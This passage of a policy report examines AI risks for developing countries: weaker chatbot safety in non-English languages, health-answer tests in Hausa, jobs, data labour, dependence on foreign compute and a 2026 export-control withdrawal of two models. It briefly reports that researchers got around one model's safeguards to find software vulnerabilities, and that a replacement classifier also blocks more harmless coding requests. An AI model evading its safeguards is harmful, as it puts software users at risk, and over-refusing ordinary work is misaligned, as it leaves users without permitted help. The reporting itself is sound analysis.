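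A chatbot can also be less safe in one language than in another. The UN Panel based this finding partly on *All Languages Matter* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2023), which tested four language models in ten languages with 2,800 prompts about crime, self-harm, insults and other risks. On average, 8.0 percent of the English answers were unsafe, compared with 22.9 percent in the other nine languages, including 47.0 percent in Bengali. For ChatGPT, the unsafe share rose from 1.0 percent in English to an average of 15.9 percent in the others.

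Those models are now three years old, so the figures are weak evidence about today's best systems. The study included no language from sub-Saharan Africa. All ten languages are among the most widely spoken in the world, and Wang and colleagues chose them partly because the models could already hold a conversation in them. They also found that a simple instruction, such as asking ChatGPT to think in English before answering in the user's language, cut its unsafe answers by 42 percent, so part of the gap came from developers' neglect rather than a deep technical limit.

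More recent evidence comes from Nigeria. *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with questions about malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis in English and in Hausa, which tens of millions of people speak in northern Nigeria and the Sahel. Five were small models that can run offline on an ordinary computer, and the sixth was a frontier model from Google. One question came from a tuberculosis patient who felt well after two months and wondered whether to stop treatment. The right answer is no, because stopping early helps the bacteria become resistant to the main drugs.

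Two Hausa speakers scored the answers against Nigerian treatment guidelines, giving 2 for a correct answer, 1 for a partial one, 0 for a wrong or useless one and −1 for a harmful one.

| Models | Average score in English | Average score in Hausa |
|---|---|---|
| Five small models | 1.57 | −0.03 |
| One frontier model | 2.00 | 1.75 |

Two of the small models had extra medical training, but it did not help them in Hausa. Some failures were obvious, such as answering in Swahili, an unrelated language. Other answers were fluent but wrong, which is more dangerous for a patient who cannot check them.

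The drop among the small models is large enough to take seriously, and both scorers found it. They agreed much less about which answers were harmful, because one thought gibberish in reply to an emergency was harmful in itself and the other did not. After settling on a common rule, the team counted 25 percent of the small models' Hausa answers as harmful.

The evidence for the frontier model's success is weaker. The team collected 128 answers. Five small models answering 24 questions each would account for 120, which leaves eight for the frontier model, four in each language. The averages for each disease suggest that all eight were about tuberculosis. Gabriel and colleagues acknowledge that they lost some of its answers to service errors, but four Hausa answers are too few to establish their conclusion that the problem lies with small models and not with Hausa.

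If they are right, though, the finding matters for the whole agenda. Safety institutes mostly test the strongest models, while a clinic with an unreliable connection may depend on a weak one. Better frontier models would help such a clinic only once small models gained the same abilities. The UN Panel reported that gaps between dominant and neglected languages are not narrowing. But local adaptation can work when it is funded. The Panel also described an AI assistant in one national health app that reached 93 percent accuracy in first-line diagnosis, against 85 percent for a comparable foreign product.

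### Jobs and export work

The evidence on jobs is much thinner. A job is exposed to AI if AI could do or change many of its tasks. An exposed worker may be displaced, meaning they lose the job, or may keep it and get more done, so a count of exposed jobs is not a forecast of unemployment. Developing countries could also lose the office work they do for foreign companies, as Abungu and colleagues warned.

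Exposure estimates suggest that poorer countries face less disruption than rich ones, at least at first. According to the UN Panel, the International Monetary Fund found that fewer jobs are exposed to AI in emerging and developing economies than in rich ones. A language model can do little of a farm labourer's work. The International Labour Organization and the World Bank found that exposure to generative AI in Latin America is concentrated among educated city workers with formal jobs.

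National averages can hide a serious problem, however, because a country with few exposed jobs may still depend on them if they bring in foreign currency or are graduates' main route into the middle class. The Panel also noted that governments relying on wage taxes could lose revenue if income shifts from workers to the owners of AI. Formal workers are the easiest to tax, so in Latin America the most exposed jobs may also be the ones whose loss would reduce tax revenue the most.

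LaForge wrote in 2024 that job displacement was still largely speculative in the United States and Europe but "already apparent" in the global South, though the article gives no figures. Two years later, the UN Panel said that current research does not allow a clear conclusion about how AI affects labour markets. It warned that policies based on existing studies, which come mostly from rich countries, may not suit the places where two thirds of the world's workers live.

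Job losses in poorer countries are also hard to see for practical reasons. When a company in London decides not to outsource its customer service to Nairobi, nobody in Nairobi is laid off. A Kenyan who does lose an office job may start selling food on the street, and a labour survey will still count that person as employed. Job losses from AI can also be overcounted, because some companies blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway. The Panel recommended that countries update their statistics and that AI developers share more data on how people use their products.

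Past job creation is somewhat reassuring, but mostly for rich countries. Roughly 60 percent of American employment in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940. New jobs may also appear after AI, but they may not be in the countries that lost the old ones.

AI can also make a job worse without eliminating it. Anthony and colleagues describe how Uber designed its software to match drivers with short, individual jobs, at first for people in rich countries who needed extra income during a recession. The company then took it to countries where taxi drivers worked informally but had strong unions. Some drivers gained steadier earnings and could plan their finances better. But drivers in Southeast Asia found it harder to organise, and therefore to bargain over the software's unexplained decisions.

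### Data and the people who prepare it

Critics use the term "data extraction" to mean that companies collect data from people in one country, process it in another and keep most of the value. Danish (2026) describes this process in *Engaging the UN Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence for the Global South*, written for the South Centre, a Geneva think tank run jointly by developing countries. Large AI companies take data from developing countries and turn it into high-quality datasets for training AI. Those countries supply data, users and labour, but get little of the resulting income.

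The media scholars Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias call this sort of appropriation "data colonialism". They argue that companies now treat people's everyday lives as a free resource, much as colonial powers treated land. They say this also happens to people in rich countries, so the theory alone does not show that developing countries suffer most.

The comparison with land is also imperfect, because a company that copies recordings leaves the originals in place. But people can lose control over how others use the data and miss out on a share of the profit. Anthony and colleagues give the example of indigenous communities whose knowledge of plants might help a company develop a drug. Technologists often expect such communities to donate their data for the public good, although it may have taken generations to gather. Two African researchers, Chijioke Okorie and Vukosi Marivate, find a warning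 about this in Igbo and Setswana sayings: "People always recommend the sharing of property when such property is not theirs." Marivate is now a member of the UN Panel.

Data held in rich countries is not always shared with researchers in developing countries. Masakhane, a network of researchers who work on African languages, wanted to train models on a collection of biblical texts in more than 300 languages. Anyone could read the texts online, but the Jehovah's Witnesses in the United States held the copyright, and the network ran into restrictions when it asked for formal permission.

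People who put present harms first face a conflict between fixing dangerous language failures and preventing data extraction. Better translation into Tigrinya, for example, requires more Tigrinya text, which a foreign company might collect without payment or consent. Strict controls on exporting data could protect a language's speakers but leave them with worse tools. A community could avoid this choice if it had the money and bargaining power to set its own terms, but few do.

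Companies also need people to prepare the data. Annotators label examples, such as buses and bicycles in photographs. Content moderators review material including suicide, murder, rape and the sexual abuse of children so that a system can learn to recognise it. Contract workers in Kenya, India and the Philippines have reviewed hundreds of items a day, often with little or no counselling, according to Anthony and colleagues. This harm is hard to reconcile with the rest of the safety agenda because some of this work makes AI products safer for their users. The shift towards synthetic data and automated feedback may spare some workers from the material but could also take away their income.

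No one knows how much value leaves developing countries in these ways. In April 2026, Danish asked the UN Panel to work out the amount and to suggest how the countries where the data originates could keep more of that value. In its July report, the Panel listed the AI supply chain, including data collection and labelling, among the subjects that need further investigation.

### Whether national law is enough

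A government could accept this evidence and still object that lending, privacy, welfare and working conditions are matters for national law. The Indian case supports this objection, since Indian authorities chose the welfare algorithm and could have stopped using it. International bodies also have limited time and cannot supervise every lender and benefits office.

The usual reply is that the supplier, the data and the profits are often abroad. A parliament can give its citizens a right to an explanation, but a local regulator may be unable to enforce it if the only people who understand the system work in California. Anthony and colleagues point out that officials also worry about driving away investment their economies need, so a country may fail to pass or enforce a law even when it has the legal right to do so. Several countries acting together would have less to fear, because a company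 could not avoid all of them as easily.

Access to evidence is another difficulty. Safety institutes examine new models through voluntary arrangements with the companies that make them, but few developing countries belong to the institutes' network. The others must trust other people's tests, a problem Pakistan's delegate raised in Geneva. Orembo proposes a regional institute under the African Union that would pool scarce experts, rather than expecting each of Africa's 54 countries to build its own. Civil society groups would contribute too, because they often hear about harms before officials do.

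LaForge warns that under common rules, licences and heavy reporting requirements that suit Brussels or Beijing could hold back young companies in Nairobi or Brasília, and might even threaten human rights there. Shared testing carries less of that risk because each government can decide what to do with the results.

The reply to the objection is therefore stronger for some harms than for others. A government that buys its own welfare software can demand an appeals process before it signs the contract, and other countries can usefully offer only money and expertise. With data work and widely used translation tools, the company that could fix the problem is often outside the affected country's reach. For example, Ethiopia's health ministry can warn hospitals about a mistranslation in Google Translate, but only Google can correct it.

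## The case for treating dependence on foreign AI as the main risk

Google could also withdraw its translation tool from Ethiopia, charge hospitals for it or change how it works, and the health ministry could not prevent this. Dependency means relying on AI, chips or cloud services that a foreign firm or state can withdraw, reprice or alter. People who treat it as the main risk argue that it limits what a country can do about every other risk. A government that cannot inspect a model has to trust other people's safety tests, and if it cannot adapt the model, it cannot fix the errors. The supplier's government could also threaten to cut off access in an unrelated dispute, such as one over trade or a UN vote.

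The United Nations report gives this argument some support. The UN Panel warned that a country that relies on foreign models and cloud services can have access to AI and still lose "practical control" over how safe the AI is and how well it suits local needs. The Panel also wrote of the "coercive power of withdrawing compute support".

### How AI reaches a user, and who can interrupt it

When a bank clerk in Dhaka asks a chatbot a question, the answer depends on companies in several countries. ASML, a Dutch company, builds the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the smallest circuits onto silicon. Nvidia, in California, designs most AI chips, and TSMC, in Taiwan, makes them with ASML's machines. Other manufacturers supply high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data quickly. Cloud companies install thousands of these chips in data centres and rent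 them out. A developer uses the chips to train a model, then runs it for customers who send requests over the internet.

The UN Panel took its figures on market concentration from a 2025 OECD paper.

| Step | Concentration | Who could cut off a buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | One firm (ASML) has 80 percent or more | ASML or the Dutch government |
| Chip design | One firm (Nvidia) has 80 percent or more | Nvidia or the US government |
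| Manufacture of leading chips | One firm (TSMC) has 80 percent or more | TSMC or Taiwan's government |
| High-bandwidth memory | Three firms have over 60 percent | The manufacturers or their governments |
| Cloud services | Three firms have over 60 percent | The cloud company or its government |
| Access to models over the internet | Three firms have over 60 percent | The developer or its government |

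The three cloud companies are Amazon, Microsoft and Google, all American. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) puts their share at two thirds.

How quickly a cut-off takes effect depends on where in this chain it happens. If ASML stopped selling machines, existing factories would keep making chips. If Nvidia stopped selling chips, a data centre could go on using the ones it had for years. But a cloud company or a model developer can end a customer's access the same day. Most developing countries rent AI and own little of the equipment, so they are most exposed to the cut-offs that take effect fastest.

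### Where the concentration figures come from

In Geneva, Bogantes Zamora attributed 75 percent of computing power to the United States, with 15 percent in China and 10 percent elsewhere. These figures come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, by Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025). They searched company announcements, existing lists and the web, and found about 500 AI systems that had at least 1 percent of the performance of the world's leading system when they began operating.

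The data from Pilz and colleagues ends in March 2025, so it was more than a year old when the UN Panel published its report. It also covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. They think the systems they missed are spread across countries in roughly the same way, but that is a judgement, and the "500 largest known clusters" are not necessarily the 500 largest. A cluster's location is also a poor guide to who uses it. A company in Nairobi can rent chips in Virginia, and an American company may be the main user of a data centre in Malaysia. The 10 percent figure could therefore understate other countries' access to compute and overstate their control of it.

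Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 counts 59 notable models from American institutions in 2025, 35 from Chinese institutions and 13 from elsewhere. Those are shares of about 55, 33 and 12 percent, so China's share of notable models is far larger than its share of known compute. The count gives every model equal weight, however many people use it, and does not show which ones a foreign developer could download. Both "elsewhere" figures also combine Britain, Germany and Japan with every developing country except China, so they don't show how little the poorest countries have.

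### Three levels of compute sovereignty

Governments often respond to these figures by promising "sovereign" AI. In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025) divide the idea into three levels: how much AI compute is located in a country, which country's companies own the data centres, and which country's companies supply the chips. They apply these levels to nine cloud providers that together hold about 70 percent of the global market.

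India shows why the levels need to be considered separately. It does fairly well on location, since Amazon, Microsoft and Google all run cloud data centres there and official policy stresses domestic hosting. Ownership is mixed, because Indian companies such as Yotta also rent out AI chips. But most of the chips come from Nvidia, so India has little sovereignty at that level. Many poorer countries fall short on location as well. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes research that distinguishes a "Compute North", with enough capacity to develop AI, from a "Compute South", which can mainly run it, and a "Compute Desert", which has no significant capacity.

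A country may find it hard to control even the data centres on its own soil. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centres outside the United States, points out that a government's legal claim over compute gives it real control only if it can enforce the claim and the company cooperates. An Indian court could order a data centre in Mumbai to keep serving a hospital, but it would struggle to make engineers in Seattle send the software updates.

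The three levels also leave out the model itself. Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian IT company, is to provide 50,000 of its employees with Claude, a family of models from the American company Anthropic. If Anthropic withdrew Claude, those employees would lose it no matter who owned the nearest data centre. Two events in 2026 showed what this kind of dependence means in practice.

### Who could use Mythos

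On 7 April, Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model very good at finding flaws in software. Kutler and Weldon (2026) report in *Anthropic's Mythos* that the company did not release it to the public because it judged that such models can now surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting flaws. Anthropic instead offered the model to selected organisations through its Project Glasswing programme, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had anything similar.

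Access to Mythos went first to the programme's partners and around 40 other organisations, according to Starling Insights' *Banks Scramble to Access Mythos AI* (2026). The five banks it lists as confirmed or reported users are all American. Anthropic next planned to give British banks access within a week, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026). In early June it planned to extend the programme to organisations in more than 15 countries. Latent Space's *Anthropic to expand Mythos access to more than 15 countries* (2026) names as recipients NATO and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which both include the United States, and Samsung and SK, which are based in South Korea, a US ally.

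Being an American ally did not always guarantee access to Mythos. The White House controlled who got the model outside the United States and told the European Commission to seek American permission first, according to *Anthropic Mythos Model* by the trade site TeckNexus. Access had started as one company's safety decision, but within a few weeks governments had to ask Washington for it. The model also worried policymakers at the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, where Bloomberg's *Mythos AI Sparks Fear and Confusion Among Global Finance Elite* (2026) found "far more questions than answers".

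The excluded countries' losses are harder to identify. A bank in Lagos uses much of the same commercial software as a bank in New York, so when a Glasswing partner finds a flaw in that software and the maker fixes it, both banks are safer. But nobody with access to Mythos had a reason to examine the code that the Lagos bank wrote for its own mobile money service, so the bank would have had to look for flaws in that code with weaker tools.

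Weaker tools may have been good enough for part of the work. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* reports that Stanislav Fort, founder of the security company AISLE, showed that eight much smaller models could detect a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had presented as a frontier discovery. This suggests that exclusion from Mythos was less of a handicap than the alarm in April implied. The test does not show that the small models were equivalent to Mythos, because recognising a flaw that someone has already found is easier than searching a whole operating system for unknown ones.

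### The withdrawal in June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, for general use, and Mythos 5, which had fewer, for the Glasswing partners. Three days later, the American government issued an export control directive that required the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter did not give specific details of the security concern.

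The company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all its customers, including Americans, whom the order did not target. Americans regained some access sooner. On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. When the government lifted the controls four days later, the company was still discussing access for international partners. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

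Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the cause. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify several software vulnerabilities. Anthropic then tested other models and found that many less capable ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. The company has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but if the conclusion is right, the order kept foreigners from an ability they could get from China anyway.

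The reactions that made headlines came from rich US allies. Euronews' *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (2026) called the withdrawal a "wake-up call". France's advisory council on AI and digital policy warned of a "kill switch" and urged a response, according to Clubic's *Scandalisé par les restrictions des modèles Fable 5 et Mythos 5* (2026). *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* (Martindale, 2026) reported that European and Canadian leaders worried that American rules could arbitrarily cut off their projects. Customers in developing countries lost the same models on the same day, and their governments had even less influence in Washington.

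The practical damage was probably small. Nobody could have built a hospital system around Fable 5 in three days, and Anthropic's other models kept working. The episode is better evidence of how the power works than of how much harm it does. A government shut down a product worldwide within hours, without notifying foreign users or giving them a procedure for objecting. That is a good reason to put dependency on an international agenda, but weaker evidence for ranking it first, since the interruption lasted less than three weeks and customers had alternatives.

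Fable 5 came back with a new safety classifier, which Anthropic trained to satisfy the government. The classifier is a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks those that look dangerous. It stops the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Negotiations between an American company and the American government therefore left a programmer in Jakarta with a slightly less useful product. After 7 July, many subscribers also had to use credits for Fable 5, which their normal limits had covered until then.

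People who put catastrophe first might welcome the power to recall a model everywhere in one day if the model were truly dangerous. Anthropic itself said that governments should be able to block unsafe models through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". An international agreement could require reasons for a withdrawal and a grace period for essential services abroad. But a grace period would give attackers more time with the model, so governments would probably want an exception for emergencies. They might disagree about what counts as an emergency.

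### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is for a country to build its own compute, though it cannot realistically match the leaders. In March 2025 the largest known AI supercomputer, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips and about $7 billion of hardware, and it needed as much power as 250,000 households. The hardware cost about $35,000 per chip, including the equipment around it. At that rate, a national system with 2,000 chips would cost about $70 million before buildings, electricity and staff. It could run existing models and train small ones.

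A national machine would also fall behind quickly. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of leading systems doubled every nine months. If that continued, the best system would be 16 times faster after three years, and a national machine that began with 1 percent of the leader's performance would fall to about 0.06 percent. S&P Global's *Compute sovereignty* points out that a private system is also complicated to run and may not match the big cloud companies' performance or range of services. The country would still buy its chips from Nvidia, although it could keep using them if an embargo came.

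American companies now sell a cheaper version of the same idea by running a "sovereign" cloud inside the customer's borders. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* looked at products from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI, and found that they give customers more control over their infrastructure and data but often "reconfigure" their dependence. In Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu's terms, such a product improves where the compute is located but largely doesn't change who owns it or whose chips it uses.

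Countries can also share the cost. If all 54 African states split a $70 million system equally, each would pay about $1.3 million. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) recommends "compute coalitions" of this sort and gives three existing examples: the EU's AI plan, a Brazilian plan that supports 100 joint research projects with Latin American and African partners, and an African initiative that develops models in African languages and charges in local currencies. Charging in local currency protects customers from exchange-rate changes. If a country's currency loses 30 percent of its value against the dollar, a cloud bill in dollars becomes 43 percent more expensive in local currency, even if the supplier's price stays the same.

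Pooling computing resources replaces some dependence on the United States with dependence on neighbours. The country that hosts the shared machine could cut off its partners during a dispute or give its own researchers priority. The members would need to agree in advance on how much time each gets and what happens if one stops paying.

Open-weight models are the cheapest remedy. Once a ministry has downloaded the weights, the developer cannot revoke them, and patients' records can stay in the country. The hardware is also affordable. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills about 1,000 gigabytes. Holding it takes at least 13 of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H100 chips, which would cost roughly $455,000 at the Colossus rate. One copy would serve a hospital group or a ministry rather than a whole country, but it would still cost a tiny fraction of what it takes to train such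 a model.

Open weights do not give full independence. A user can adapt the model but usually cannot rebuild it, because the developer has not released the training data. The developer may also keep its next model private, leaving users with one that slowly becomes outdated. Smaller models need less hardware but can be much worse. In the Nigerian health tests, five models that ran offline failed in Hausa. Open weights also create risks for other countries, because the developer cannot cut off someone who misuses the model. A clinic in Kano could keep using it despite a foreign export order, but so could a criminal who wants help with a cyberattack.

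The last option is to play suppliers off against each other. Chatham House describes most countries as choosing between proprietary American systems and open-weight Chinese models. A government that can use either has more bargaining power than one tied to a single supplier, and Kimi K2.7's results suggest that for some tasks it would lose little by switching. But a Chinese company can also change its terms, and a country that chooses one side may come under pressure from the other, since the United States now leads one grouping, Pax Silica, and China leads another, WAICO. Staff also need to prepare for a switch before a crisis, by testing the second model in local languages and making sure their software runs with it.

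### Whether dependence is just ordinary trade

Most countries import medicines, aircraft and oil, and hardly anyone thinks each should produce its own. Even the leading AI countries depend on others. American companies, for example, need Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories to make their chips. Self-reliance is expensive, and a government that waits for domestic AI may leave its farmers and doctors without AI in the meantime. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that for countries behind the technological frontier, adopting AI quickly can matter more than sovereignty.

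A hypothetical example illustrates the strength of this objection. A hospital network pays $1 million a year for a foreign AI service, and a sudden cut-off would cost it $20 million. A domestic replacement would cost $3 million a year. Even if the domestic service never fails, the extra $2 million is worth paying only if the chance of a cut-off is above 10 percent a year (2 ÷ 20). If the network instead keeps the foreign service and adds an open-weight model as a backup for $200,000 a year, the loss from a cut-off falls to $5 million. The backup reduces the loss by $15 million, so it pays for itself if the chance of a cut-off is above about 1.3 percent a year (0.2 ÷ 15). The domestic replacement would cost $1.8 million a year more than the foreign service and backup together, so it would be worth buying only if that chance were above 36 percent (1.8 ÷ 5).

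On these numbers, the objection defeats the case for full self-reliance but not the case for preparing for a cut-off. It also leaves out coercion. The threat of a cut-off may be enough to change how a country votes or whom it trades with, and a country that resists makes a cut-off more likely. Trade usually limits such threats because both sides have something to lose. The Netherlands can respond to American pressure by threatening to withhold ASML's chipmaking machines, but Malawi has no comparable export.

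CSET also observes that a state can seek sovereignty in some parts of the technology and rely on foreign suppliers for the rest. For a poor country, that probably means using the best foreign model for most things and paying for a tested backup where suddenly losing the model would hurt people, such as in hospitals and payment systems.

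## The case that being left behind is the greater danger

A country can avoid depending on foreign AI by not using AI, but then its patients, pupils and farmers go without whatever the technology could do for them. People who see this as the greater danger argue that a benefit someone never receives is a loss like any other. If a rule keeps a diagnostic tool that would have saved children's lives out of clinics for two years, children die because of the rule, although nobody can identify which ones. These advocates want international bodies to count the harm done by caution as well as the harm done by AI, and they think that in poor countries caution does more harm than AI.

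*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, lists "missed uses" as a concern alongside misuse. The term means failing to use and share AI's benefits out of too much caution. In the report's example, teaching with AI may put pupils' privacy at risk, but hundreds of millions of pupils lack good schooling, so refusing to use it also has a downside.

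Rejecting an AI tool can have a higher opportunity cost (the value of what someone gives up) in poor countries, because people there often have no good alternative. A patient in Oslo whose hospital decides against the tool still sees a doctor, while a patient in a remote clinic may see nobody with medical training. The same tool could therefore be a bad choice in Oslo and a good one in the clinic, even with the same error rate. But it still has to be better than nothing, and some of the small models' Hausa answers about malaria and tuberculosis were worse than no answer.

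### Two ways to fall behind

Besides missing out on benefits, a country can fall behind by losing export work to automation, the danger that Abungu and colleagues described. United Nations University's *Algorithm divide* adds that AI is taking over call-centre work, data entry and transcription before most developing economies have access to the technology. A country that hoped to follow Kenya may therefore find that foreign customers no longer need its workers.

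The damage could last because, although a government can tax the people who gain from AI and support those who lose, no institution does this between countries on a large scale. Proenca (2026), in *How to accelerate catch-up growth after transformative AI*, warns that hundreds of millions of people could fall further behind if AI speeds up growth in rich countries and poor ones fail to catch up, and that some would go hungry and die earlier than necessary. Proenca assumes, rather than predicts, that AI will transform rich economies.

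Slowing frontier AI would postpone new benefits, but it would also give Kenya's call centres more time before automation reaches them. A government that mainly fears losing export work therefore has some reason to want that slowdown.

### Who makes the argument

At a summit in New Delhi on 12 September 2026, the leaders of BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, recognised in a joint declaration that AI presents "immense opportunities" for growth and sustainable development (Zhang, 2026, *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi*). *AI might kill us all but we want it* (Irish Times, 2026) describes a hope among developing countries that AI will let them skip entire stages of technology, as many people did when they got a mobile phone without ever having a landline.

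Less than two weeks later, Nigeria refused to surrender to "paranoia" in a statement from President Bola Tinubu, delivered by Vice President Shettima. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, went further at the same General Assembly. Jahangir and Hendrix report that he promised not to "regulate preemptively" and offered limited liability to companies that operate with AI agents.

The South Centre, the developing countries' think tank in Geneva, also puts benefits first but draws a very different conclusion. Its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) calls AI "first and foremost a development issue" for the Global South. It asks for infrastructure funding, including a Global Fund on AI, and help with skills. It also calls on governments to treat training data as a sovereign resource and require the sharing of AI knowledge and technology.

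Milei blames regulation for holding countries back. The South Centre blames a lack of electricity, computing power, finance and skills, and some of its remedies would need more international rules. Its earlier paper, *AI and the Global South* (2026), recommends flexible national rules that combine safeguards with support for innovation. So a government can believe that being left behind is the main danger without opposing regulation.

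### Pakistan's condition for slowing down

Pakistan has tried to combine the fear of being left behind with the fear of losing control of AI. Its foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, set out this position in September at a UN Security Council briefing on AI and international security. Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026) covers the briefing in detail.

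Dar began by saying that the foremost priority was to keep human judgement at every stage of designing, developing and integrating AI. He said that humans must be able to limit the speed and nature of its future capabilities, and he asked for regulations and other guardrails. Someone who puts catastrophic risk first could have said much of this.

Dar then warned that pacing must not become "gatekeeping". He argued that if a few countries or companies set the pace while restrictions hold everyone else back, existing divides will grow and a safety agenda could become "a strategy of technological exclusion". Since everyone would bear the risks of uncontrolled AI, he said, a "handful of companies or capitals" should not decide alone how to manage them. He wanted those decisions made in open forums under the UN, with every state taking part.

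The condition has two parts: who decides on the restrictions and whom they bind. A worldwide limit on the largest training runs could satisfy the second part, because it would bind those in the lead and give others time to catch up. A ban on selling advanced chips to Pakistan would not, since American developers could carry on as before. The first part is harder to satisfy. A limit agreed between the United States and China might narrow the gap, but only two governments would have decided on it.

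Pakistan is also a founding member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation (WAICO), a Chinese initiative that Dar praised. Membership is consistent with his call for universal participation, but it also gives Pakistan somewhere else to seek technology if Washington restricts access.

### How restrictions could cost poorer countries

The simplest harm is delay. If a new model spends six months in testing in California, a hospital in Lusaka that would have used it waits six months too. A staged release can make the wait longer, as it did with Mythos.

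Compliance costs are often fixed, so they hurt small companies most. If a safety audit costs $200,000, a company with $1 billion in sales would hardly notice, but a Nairobi start-up with sales of $400,000 would spend half its revenue on it. A foreign supplier will also stay away from a small country that requires its own audit if it expects to earn only $100,000 there. Countries can reduce this cost by accepting each other's audits, which is a good reason for poor states to support interoperability.

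Limits on open-weight models could take away the cheapest way to adapt AI. eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on digital trade, reports that high-income countries have 17 percent of the world's population but account for 87 percent of notable AI models and 91 percent of venture capital funding. It adds that open-source technology lets developing countries fit tools to local conditions without rebuilding the underlying technology. The South Centre wants governments to promote open-source AI for this reason, and to avoid being locked in to one supplier. *An Open Door*, from the American think tank CSIS, predicts that the dispute over open and closed models will directly affect AI development in the Global South.

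Export controls, such as the June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, are the clearest case of gatekeeping because they apply to foreigners by design.

| Restriction | Whom it binds directly | Likely cost to a country without frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the largest training runs | Frontier developers | New abilities arrive later |
| Testing before release | Frontier developers | A wait for each new model |
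| Limits on releasing model weights | Developers of capable open-weight models | Fewer models to adapt and keep |
| Export controls on chips or models | Foreign buyers and users | No access, or access by permission |
| Licences for using AI in clinics or banks | Local users and their suppliers | Higher prices and fewer suppliers |

### Building models and using them

Most of the restrictive proposals before international bodies concern how companies build and release frontier models, not how people use AI. None of the demands in the Finnish and Norwegian call, for example, would stop a clinic from using a model already on sale. A minister who opposes such proposals because AI can help farmers and schools therefore has to show that the help depends on unreleased models.

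Restrictions on frontier AI can sometimes leave people further behind. A clinic that depends on small offline models, for example, may have to wait longer for one that works in Hausa, because developers often use their largest models to improve their small ones. But many obstacles would remain even if every frontier restriction disappeared, such as the lack of electricity that keeps some schools from using any new model.

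Rules on use would affect poor countries more directly, but national governments usually write these rules and can adjust them. A health ministry could allow an AI tool in clinics that have no doctor while requiring more evidence before a city hospital uses it. Export controls are different because the government that imposes them is not accountable to the people who lose access.

### How large the benefits are

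Some of the best evidence comes from small trials. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (Google DeepMind, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which teachers led pupils in using the company's Gemini tutor for eight weeks. Maths scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a year of typical progress. That gain would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile.

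The stronger students gained most, so a tutor like this could narrow the gap between Sierra Leone and richer countries while widening the gap within a classroom. The students also had teachers to guide them, so the result might not hold for a child who has only a phone.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) reports on an AI assistant in Kenya that reads a clinician's notes during a visit and warns of possible mistakes. It covers 39,849 visits to 15 clinics run by Penda Health, a Nairobi company that worked with OpenAI on the study. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the visits and found that clinicians with the assistant made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors than those without it.

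The study found no clear difference in how patients fared afterwards, which is the result that matters most. Both this study and the Sierra Leone trial involved companies that sell the underlying models. The Kenyan assistant used GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in 2024, so a limit on building more capable models would not have taken it away from Penda's clinicians, though an export ban on existing models could have.

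Estimates for whole economies vary widely. Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026) reports an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could add about 4 percent to sub-Saharan Africa's economy over the next decade under the right conditions. It also cites the World Bank as saying that developing countries could achieve a century's worth of development in ten years if they fill gaps in electricity, connectivity and skills.

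If a century of development means 100 years of income growth at 2 percent a year, fitting it into a decade would mean multiplying incomes about sevenfold, which takes growth of about 22 percent a year. The World Bank may also have had health and schooling in mind, where progress can be faster, but its figure is still better read as an aspiration than as a forecast. Proenca, who badly wants poor countries to catch up, expects the first wave of AI that does mental work to give them a relatively small growth boost.

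Even if AI boosts an economy only slightly, delaying it can be expensive. In a hypothetical country with a $100 billion economy, AI adds $0.4 billion in the first year, $0.8 billion in the second, and so on up to $4 billion in the tenth, for a total of $22 billion. If all AI arrives two years late, the country gets $14.4 billion over the same decade and loses $7.6 billion, about a third of the benefit. If a rule delays only the newest models, and these provide a tenth of the benefit, the loss is about $0.76 billion. The case against a rule therefore depends heavily on how much of AI the rule would delay.

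All these estimates also assume that people can make good use of the technology. The UN Panel found that access alone does not bring gains, and the South Centre told the Geneva meeting that access without the ability to use AI "does not amount to inclusion". The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* gives examples of what adaptation can do, including more diabetes screening in Bangladesh and weather forecasts that cut costs for Indian farmers. But people who cannot read or cannot afford a smartphone will need AI that works through voice calls on a basic phone, according to the Oman Observer. Gaurav Nayyar, the director of the World Bank report, called the window for getting this right "narrow".

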